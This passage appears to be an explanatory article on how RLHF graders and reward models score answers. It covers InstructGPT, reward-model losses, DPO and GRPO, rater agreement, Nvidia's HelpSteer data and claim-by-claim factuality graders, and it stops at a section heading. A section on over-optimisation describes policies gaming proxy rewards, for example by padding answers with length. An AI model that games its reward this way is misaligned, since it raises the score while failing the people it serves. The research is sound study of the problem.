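# Scoring language model answers for factuality, coherence and safety in reinforcement learning from human feedback

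## How a graded answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well under human judgements or a model of those judgements. After pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word of documents, a language model does not reliably answer questions. It continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be a fact, another question or loosely related trivia. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents RLHF as a response to goals that are hard to specify. Few people could write a formula for a good answer to a request for advice, but most can compare two answers and say which they prefer. Developers collect thousands of these judgements, convert them into scores, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

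The policy is the model being trained. A grader scores its answers. Graders are either people, called raters, or language models prompted with grading instructions, called judges.

### Four qualities and one short answer

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence answer on how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and the model replies: "Scrub them with a mixture of household bleach and vinegar, because the acid makes the bleach a stronger disinfectant."

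Factuality, often called correctness on rating sheets, is whether the claims in an answer are true. The answer passes because acid does make bleach a stronger disinfectant. It also passes on coherence, which is whether an answer is clear and consistent with itself and with the conversation. Safety is whether an answer avoids enabling or causing harm, as a written policy defines harm. The answer fails badly on this because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Alignment, when developers use the word for a score, means that an answer does what the user intended and follows the developer's rules of behaviour. The reply is one sentence long, as requested, but the user presumably also wanted to avoid injury, so a careful grader would fail it on alignment too.

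A holistic score combines factuality, coherence and safety into one overall grade, without separate criteria. A rater who checks the chemistry in a reply but overlooks a gas hazard might give the reply six out of seven.

Criteria for raters are hard to define. OpenAI told the raters of its InstructGPT models, which it built from GPT-3 in 2022, to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team measured truthfulness instead of honesty because judging honesty would require comparing an answer with what the model "believes", which nobody could observe directly. The team also tried having raters flag "potentially harmful" answers, but dropped the flag because raters had to speculate about how somebody would use the text. It then asked narrower questions, such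 as whether an answer contains violent content or denigrates a protected class.

### The loop, as OpenAI ran it for InstructGPT

The process starts with prompts, most of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. About 40 contractors wrote others. The contractors also wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced the starting model.

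OpenAI's raters graded between four and nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. They gave every answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it followed the instruction, made up information or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. OpenAI used only the rankings to train the reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number predicting how well raters would like an answer. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The answers to the yes-or-no questions helped OpenAI evaluate its models but did not directly affect the reward.

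The last stage runs without raters. The policy writes an answer to one of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with better-than-expected scores more probable. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds. A developer can then have raters compare new answers from the improved policy and repeat the process.

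Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should draw only on text in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. OpenAI had raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to judge the finished model, a choice that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge and leave to later work.

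### Two ways to fit a reward model

Rankings and ratings call for different training formulas. For pairs, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater will prefer either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1, this loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the other, and the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

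The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. An answer with a score of 3 is expected to be preferred to an answer to the same prompt with a score of 2, but its score doesn't show that it is good. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

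Regression trains a model to predict the rating of a single answer. The loss is the squared error, (predicted rating − actual rating)². If a rater gives an answer 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.64. Predicting the average rating minimises squared error, which is a drawback when raters disagree. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, the model learns to predict 3, even though no rater gave that rating.

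For years developers had no fair comparison of Bradley–Terry and regression reward models, because the first kind trains on preferences between pairs of answers and the second on ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected preferences for pairs of answers that Nvidia's raters had also rated on five attributes. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter base and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must score the better of two answers higher. Regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0%, and plain Bradley–Terry reached 91.5%. A Bradley–Terry loss that gave more weight to strong preferences reached 92.7%, or 93.7% when training started from the regression model.

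These differences are small, and the benchmark tests only whether the better of two answers gets the higher score. It therefore does not test the main appeal of regression, which is a score that means something on its own. Ratings also miss some preferences. In 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them.

### The drift penalty, GRPO and DPO

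A policy that chases the reward model's score without restraint soon writes text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each answer it equals

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength. The average of this log ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. OpenAI used a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that setting, an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) loses one full point of reward if the policy has made each token about 28% more probable than it was at the start. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for such a penalty: it keeps the policy among answers that the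 reward model can score accurately, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

PPO also needs a value model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward so that each result can be compared with it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

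When every answer in a group earns the same reward, that reward gives the policy no training signal. Because the calculation divides by the spread of rewards within the group, a group whose rewards differ slightly affects the policy as strongly as one whose rewards differ widely, even if the slight differences are only noise in the grader.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the reward-minus-penalty objective and solved it on paper. The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales, and that equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

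reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the last term. The rest can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the policy trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model or any sampling during training.

A judge can also replace the trained reward model by grading each new answer, with the grade used as the reward. This method had become common by 2026. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), the judge compares an answer with documents from a web search and returns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. GRPO uses that number directly as the reward. The experiments also tested alternatives, including a judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. A judge can also check an answer against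 a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert treats rubrics as an established source of reward for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

Using a language model as the grader saves the cost of collecting thousands of human comparisons, but its grades are not necessarily accurate. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human grades are noisy with little bias, while machine grades have little noise but more bias, including a measured tendency of judges to prefer their own answers. Noise tends to average out over many grades, but bias does not, and a policy in training will encounter the same bias thousands of times.

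### What agreement between graders can show

Most prompts have no answer key, so developers usually start by checking whether independent graders agree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as a second rater would. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters in the held-out group with 69.6%.

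Whether 73% is a good figure depends on what guessing would achieve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, reports 72% agreement between raters who chose the better of two summaries, a task where random choices would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa builds this correction in. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

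kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Two raters check 100 answers for safety. Each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Raters who assigned labels at random at the same rates would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

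The figure is so low because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them thought unsafe. They must have agreed on 85 safe answers and 5 unsafe ones, which means that each flagged 5 answers that the other passed. The summary raters agreed 72% of the time against a chance level of 50%, which also gives 0.44. Raw agreement percentages from different tasks are close to useless for comparison, especially for safety, where nearly every answer is harmless.

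Kappa in this form counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense on a five-point scale, where scores of 1 and 5 conflict far more than scores of 4 and 5. Weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the distance between the scores. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of that distance, so a disagreement of one point has a penalty of 1, two points 4 and four points 16. Kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total expected by chance.

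Wang and colleagues used this version of kappa for preferences graded on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and found a kappa of 0.489 in the raw data. They then kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs with an average grade near zero raised it to 0.878. Keeping the most similar grades raises agreement by construction, without making the raters more reliable, and the discarded pairs include cases on which people really do differ. Such filtering also doesn't always improve the reward model. In the summarisation project, removing low-confidence labels generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help. Pooling labels worked better there. The majority view of three raters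 matched the researchers' own labels 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

High agreement between raters shows that their grades are consistent, but a developer also needs the grades to be valid, meaning that they capture the quality they are supposed to capture. Raters who know no Latin could grade English translations of Cicero on fluency and agree almost perfectly, but their kappa would not show whether the translations were right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of RLHF to language models, warns of a related problem when the same people supply the training grades and evaluate the finished model. A good result then shows only that training fitted the model to their judgements, which may be poor, and training rewards the model for exploiting any quirks in how they label.

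### Proxy reward and over-optimisation

Training maximises a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while that quality stays the same or falls. It does not require cunning. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will then drift towards answers far longer than anyone would choose to read.

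Researchers had often seen such failures but had seldom measured them carefully, because doing so requires many human grades. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic attempt by replacing the human graders with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

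The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b, so optimisation that travels twice the ideal distance gives back everything it had won. After fitting the formula on values of n up to 1,000, the researchers checked it on values up to 60,000, and it held. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula with log d in place of the second d, and it used up far more KL divergence both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of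 every size were barely better than chance.

A stronger drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, and PPO already restrains policy changes, which complicates the comparison. Still, the result suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a flawed reward model but does not fix the flaw.

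In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate how far training can safely move a model to the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable true reward grows with the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly that logarithm, further drift brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

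Tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons measured how peak reward depends on the amount of data. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the peak rewards closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Over that 500-fold increase in data, the square root of the logarithm rises by only 40%. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

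Both experiments also treat the gold model as right by definition. They can therefore measure what goes wrong when a reward model copies its grader imperfectly, but not the damage done when the grader, human or machine, gives high marks to a wrong answer.

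## Human ratings of correctness and coherence in Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets

Between 2023 and 2025, Zhilin Wang's team at the chipmaker Nvidia released four sets of human grades for training reward models, along with its rating guidelines and agreement figures. Preference data records which answer a rater liked but not why, so a reward model can easily learn to favor longer answers. To address this, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) began with *HelpSteer*, in which about 200 American raters scored 37,120 answers separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Only one rater scored each answer, so the dataset has no measure of agreement between raters.

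*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected at least three ratings per answer. A reward model built on the same 70-billion-parameter base model scored 66.1% on RewardBench when trained on the first dataset and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, which has only 21,362 answers. The improvement can't be attributed to the extra raters alone, because HelpSteer2 also had new prompts and answers from stronger models.

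### Five scores for each answer

HelpSteer2 pairs each of 10,681 prompts with two answers. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Nvidia removed prompts that were not in English or that contained code, because its raters could not judge them. The raters scored every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness is the overall quality of the answer. A 4 means that it fully met the spirit of the request, and a 0 that it missed the point entirely.
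- Correctness covers completeness as well as truth. A 4 means that nothing is false and nothing necessary is missing, a 2 means a mixture of right and wrong, and a 0 means that everything is wrong or irrelevant.
- Coherence is clarity and self-consistency. A 4 means no contradictions and an easy train of thought, a 3 allows one or two confusing places, and a 0 means that nobody could make sense of the answer. Raters also ticked boxes for repetition, changes of style and contradictions.
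- Complexity runs from language that a child would understand (0) to the language of an expert (4).
- Verbosity is length relative to what the prompt called for, so two answers of equal length can get different scores.

Annotators marked safety separately as pass or fail. Nvidia left unsafe content out of the dataset, so a reward built from these scores has no safety component.

The guidelines include example answers with ratings. One prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, with a plus sign before each item. An answer that blames the disease on a tainted soul gets 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence, since it is nonsense but a reader can follow it. A long list of real treatments gets 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and the full 4 for coherence, even though it uses hyphens instead of plus signs and breaks off in the middle of a word.

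About 29% of the prompts are conversations with several turns. Raters scored only the last reply, taking the earlier turns into account. For licensing reasons, Nvidia had replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with text from its own model. Nvidia acknowledges that some of the resulting conversations contain contradictions, so some raters had to judge whether a reply was consistent with a contradictory conversation.

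### Three to five raters and several rounds of checks

About 1,000 raters, all in the United States, rated answers for HelpSteer2 through the contractor Scale AI. Three people scored each answer, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it. Answers had an average of 3.41 raters, which implies that about a fifth of them had five. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a clearly higher score.

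Agreement between raters was low at first. Nvidia and Scale AI then clarified the guidelines on points that had confused raters, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of raters whom it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Where five people had scored an answer, Nvidia kept the three ratings closest to each other. It then dropped the roughly 10% of prompts whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. In total, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

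The table shows quadratic weighted kappa at each stage, with the mean and spread of the released scores.

| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, after checks | Kappa, after final filter | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
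| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

### Agreement after the dissenting ratings have gone

Some of the rise in kappa for correctness, from 0.472 to 0.793, probably reflects better rating. Clearer guidelines and removing careless raters both help. But keeping only the closest ratings raises kappa even if the rating itself doesn't improve, as it did for Nvidia's preference grades. Dropping disputed answers has the same effect.

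If five raters marked each answer good or bad by tossing a coin, at least three of the marks would always match. Keeping the three closest marks would therefore give perfect agreement (a kappa of 1), even though the marks would contain no information about the answers.

Dropping disputed answers has a similar but weaker effect. If three raters each pick a score from 0 to 4 at random, there are 125 equally likely combinations and kappa is 0. Nvidia dropped every answer whose scores spanned more than 2 points, which would leave 65 of these combinations. The average squared difference between two raters would then be 1.54, compared with 3.08 expected by chance from the remaining scores, so kappa would be 0.50.

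Nvidia's final filter had a much smaller effect than the one in this example, because real raters do not score at random and the filter removed about 10% of the data rather than 48%. The effect is still visible in the table. The filter used only helpfulness scores, and it raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which closely follows helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. To estimate how well a new rater would agree with the existing ones, a developer needs a figure from before the selection. For correctness, that figure lies somewhere between 0.47 and 0.79, and the published numbers do not narrow the range.

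Averaging several raters makes a score more reliable without deleting anyone's view. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, estimates the gain:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of raters and r the reliability of one. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like r. Nvidia's first ratings would therefore give a reliability of about 0.73 for the average of three correctness scores, but only 0.38 for coherence.

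Filtering can still produce a better training set. When Wang and colleagues retrained their *HelpSteer2-Preference* reward model without removing the pairs on which raters differed widely, its RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. It fell to 92.3% when they also used every rating instead of the closest three. In its earlier summarisation project, OpenAI generally got worse results when it removed low-confidence labels, so the benefit of filtering may depend on the data.

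### Why coherence is hard to score

Raters at first agreed less on coherence than on any of the other four attributes, but by the end they agreed on it as much as on complexity. One cause of the low agreement was the definition, which initially left raters unsure about earlier turns in the conversation. A larger cause was probably that most answers were already coherent, which left little variation for raters to agree about. The mean coherence score rose from 3.30 in the first dataset to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, and a mean of 3.64 implies that at least 64% of answers got the full 4.

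The squared disagreement expected by chance is roughly twice the variance of the scores, or 0.84 for coherence and 3.2 for correctness. An average squared disagreement of 0.5 would give a kappa of 0.41 for coherence and 0.84 for correctness. Both are close to the final figures in the table, so the raters may well have differed by similar amounts on the two attributes. The low kappa for coherence means that the scores distinguish poorly between answers, but not that the raters were unusually careless.

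Two answers can both deserve a 4 for coherence even when one is plainly easier to read, and raters did notice such differences when they compared answers. Wang and colleagues had raters write a few sentences explaining each preference, then used a language model to classify the explanations. The model classified 30.3% of them as discussing coherence or clarity, 61.4% correctness and 8.0% complexity.

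Automatic measures also have limits. For the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues measured the coherence of their trained models' answers by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. They used Llama 2 13B because it distinguished real documents from copies with shuffled sentences, with 99.7% accuracy on legal texts and 98.5% on Reddit posts. But shuffling produces a crude kind of incoherence, and a long answer that recommends a drug at the start and warns against it at the end could have low perplexity throughout.

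Later work has used the coherence scores more than it has tested them. *ORBIT* (2026) presents a method of the same name for steering a model without further training, and applies it to three HelpSteer attributes: helpfulness, coherence and brevity. One rival method in the same experiments selects examples of coherent answers by requiring a score above 3, which on this scale means the maximum, 4.

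Conversations are longer in the newest dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which gave raters an average of 3.5 turns and 2,638 characters of context, up from 2.8 turns and 711 characters. Its agreement figures are for raters' overall preference between two answers, so they do not show whether people can agree about coherence over a long exchange.

### Whether correctness is a separate measurement

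Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.853 in the first dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all answers are coherent, their helpfulness depends largely on accuracy. The correlation may also be high because the rating sheet defines helpfulness as overall quality and includes task completion in correctness, and because the same person gives both scores.

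The amount of noise in the ratings allows a rough test of whether raters measured correctness separately from overall quality. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the final kappas of 0.79 imply a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of three raters. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the averages would correlate at only about 0.92 even if the two attributes were identical. The observed correlation is slightly higher, most likely because the errors are shared, as when a rater who likes an answer too much scores it too high on both. The test is weak because it treats kappa as a reliability, but it gives no evidence that raters judged the two attributes separately.

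Coherence does look like a separate attribute. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.498, and only about 0.62 after the same correction for noise.

Training results also showed no measurable benefit from adding the other four scores to helpfulness for a single overall reward. A regression model that predicted all five attributes reached 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0% for a model that predicted helpfulness alone, even though Wang and colleagues chose the weights on the five attributes by searching for the best result on RewardBench itself.

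These ratings may be more useful to a developer who wants to adjust each quality independently. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses combinations of the five attributes to represent different users' preferences, and tests how well models follow each combination. But the dataset can't easily represent a user who cares about correctness and not helpfulness, because few of its answers score high on one and low on the other.

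### From five scores to one reward

To build the reward model, Nvidia added a linear layer to Llama 3 70B. At the end of an answer, this layer converts the model's internal representation into five numbers, one for each attribute, and training minimises the squared error between these numbers and the raters' scores. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so Wang and colleagues combined three of the five:

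reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

An answer rated 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence gets 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95. An answer rated 4, 2 and 4 gets 2.6 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 6.0. The more accurate answer scores 0.95 higher, although raters found it less helpful.

The losing answer mixes true and false statements, but its reward of 6.0 is still slightly above the reward of about 5.87 that the average scores in HelpSteer2 would give. Before training, Nvidia subtracted the mean reward of the HelpSteer2 answers and divided by the standard deviation, so a 6.0 would become a small positive reward.

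A weighted sum also lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another. Lowering correctness from 4 to 3 reduces the score by 0.8, and raising coherence from 2 to 4 increases it by 0.9. If helpfulness stays the same, training favours the clearer but less accurate answer.

Nvidia chose the weights that best separated the better answers from the worse ones on RewardBench prompts, so they don't measure how much truth matters compared with clarity. A similar search for a larger, 340-billion-parameter reward model gave helpfulness a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.65, and correctness 0.74 instead of 0.8. When two scores are nearly identical, a developer can move weight between them with little effect on the total, so neither weight means much alone. For the benchmark, Nvidia also weighted the smaller model's complexity score at 0.55 and its verbosity score at −0.4, but left both out of the training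 reward.

Nvidia then trained a policy on this reward with PPO. The policy's average score on MT Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded by GPT-4, rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. Its score fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on subjects where people often hold false beliefs. The TruthfulQA score is the share of probability that the model assigns to the true options.

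Wang and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format caused the decline. HelpSteer2 has few multiple-choice prompts, so PPO could have made the policy worse at such questions without making its ordinary answers less true. Confirming this would require training with more multiple-choice prompts or fact-checking the policy's written answers.

The same weighted score did not cause this damage in another experiment. Nvidia had its model write ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answer in each group. The model's TruthfulQA score stayed at 0.63. That run used different prompts and a different starting model, so it is unclear what caused the difference. In both cases, though, the reward model could not look anything up, so it could only predict from the text how raters would have scored an answer's correctness.

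### From ratings to preferences

Later in 2024, Nvidia released the preferences that its raters had recorded alongside their HelpSteer2 scores. After scoring both answers, each rater had to say which was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid. Nvidia did not allow ties because it wanted raters to look harder for differences.

These grades were used in the comparison where regression and Bradley–Terry training performed almost equally. Wang and colleagues also made the pairs from the existing helpfulness scores instead of the recorded preferences. This method scored about 92.9% on RewardBench, compared with 93.7% when it used the recorded preferences, so asking raters to compare answers directly added less than one percentage point.

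The preference guidelines also ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, and clarity last. If only one answer was correct, raters were to mark it "much better". They were to use "slightly better" when the answers did not differ in correctness or instruction-following, and to choose the shorter answer when everything else was equal. Under these rules, a clear style can't make up for a factual error, although it can in the weighted sum.

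Scores from a reward model trained on preferences are harder to use for filtering data than predicted ratings. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful", so a developer can discard every training example rated below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model, which was trained on preferences, gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse one.

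Reinforcement learning with this reward model worked well by the measures Nvidia used. Training a version of Llama 3.1 70B with it raised the model's win rate on Arena Hard from 55.7% to 85.0%. In Arena Hard, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with answers from an older model. The trained model's answers to MT Bench questions also became 27% longer. Wang and colleagues think the extra text was useful, because the model also did well on a benchmark that corrects for length.

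### Specialist raters and two vendors

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs of answers and used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. Pairs on general subjects, which make up 46% of the total, had no such requirement. Raters could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

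Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, again after keeping the three closest preferences for each pair and removing pairs on which even these three differed widely. The comparable figure for the previous dataset is 0.843, which also includes pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Both figures were calculated from the selected ratings, so neither measures how much the raters agreed at first.

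Scale AI supplied the raters for general subjects, science and code, and they most often called one answer "better". Translated supplied the raters for the other languages. They graded more cautiously, and their average preferences clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to commit to a preference, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that competing models gave answers of similar quality.

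Neither reason fits all the evidence. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, but so did the code prompts, and Scale AI's raters gave strong preferences on those. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, and their grades clustered around zero. The two companies graded different material, so the dataset can't separate the raters' habits from the difficulty of the tasks. A trial in which both companies graded the same pairs could separate the two.

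These patterns affect kappa too. The multilingual grades vary less than the general ones, and a narrow spread lowers kappa, as it did for coherence. Kappa is 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and 0.896 for general subjects, but the two groups of raters seem to have disagreed by almost the same amount. Working back from the published spreads gives a rough average squared disagreement of about 0.83 for the multilingual pairs and 0.87 for the general ones.

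The choice of data had a larger effect on the reward models. Wang and colleagues trained one on the English pairs and another on the multilingual pairs, then tested how often each scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. When both answers were short, the English model did so in 84.6% of cases and the multilingual model in 84.7%. When the incorrect answer was longer, the English model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model to 78.3%. Raters had instructions to penalise needless length, but the English model was still biased towards longer answers.

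Code showed a similar gap between raters' preferences and correctness. Nvidia asked its code raters to consider comments and programming style as well as whether a program worked. On a benchmark that measures only correctness, a reward model trained only on their preferences picked the correct program 54.8% of the time, little better than guessing.

The English reward model nevertheless produced the best-scoring policy. Training with it raised the win rate on Arena Hard from 62.4% to 87.0%, while training with the multilingual reward model raised it only to 69.8%. A language model judged those comparisons, so the higher win rate may partly reflect the same bias if that judge also favours long answers.

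## Factuality scored claim by claim in training experiments

Nvidia's reward models scored correctness using only the text of an answer. A claim-by-claim grader instead splits the answer into checkable statements, searches for evidence on each, and counts how many are supported. Researchers first built these graders to compare finished models. When teams began using them as rewards for reinforcement learning, training sometimes produced answers that scored well but were less useful. Much of the later work tries to prevent this.

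### From an answer to a percentage

Suppose a model writes, "The Eiffel Tower, built by Gustave Eiffel's company, opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall. It is the tallest structure in France." A language model first extracts the atomic claims, which are single statements that a reader could check separately. The four claims here are about the tower's builder, its opening date, its height and its being the tallest structure in France. The extractor replaces "it" with "the Eiffel Tower" so that the last claim makes sense on its own, and it copies mistakes without correcting them.

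The grader then searches for evidence on each claim and uses a second prompt to have a language model judge whether that evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is inconclusive. Three of the claims pass, and the fourth fails because a radio mast at Allouis is taller.

factual precision = supported claims / all claims = 3/4 = 75%

A claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts normally counts as unsupported. The score also depends on how finely the extractor divides the answer into claims. If it had kept the date and the height together as one claim, the same answer would have scored 2/3, or 67%.

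### How the graders compare with people

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this claim-by-claim method in *FActScore*. People checked the claims in model-written biographies against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography, and found support for only 58% of ChatGPT's claims. An automatic version estimated a model's overall share of supported claims with an error of less than 2%.

That accuracy is good enough to rank models, but training needs a score for every answer, and opposite mistakes can cancel out in an average. If a grader checks 100 claims, passing ten false ones and failing ten true ones, the share it passes is exactly right even though 20 of its labels are wrong.

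Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, compared human labels claim by claim with those from SAFE, their grader that uses Google searches. The labels agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the human annotators in 19. If every label on which the two agreed was right, SAFE was right about 93% of the time (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%). The figure would be lower if SAFE and the annotators sometimes made the same mistake.

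FActScore and SAFE treat every statement as checkable, which suits biographies better than advice or fiction. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against Google search results. Human evaluators found its extracted claims more sensible than those of earlier methods in a comparison covering eight kinds of long answer.

OpenAI published a similar check in its GPT-5 system card (2025). People independently assessed claims that its web-connected grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims each side called false. Kappa would be 0.5 if both called half of them false, but only 0.22 if both called a fifth of them false, because chance agreement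 would then be 68%. In both the SAFE and GPT-5 checks, the grader's developers settled the disagreements themselves, so the finding that the grader outperformed people should be treated with some caution.

### Meta's three-part reward

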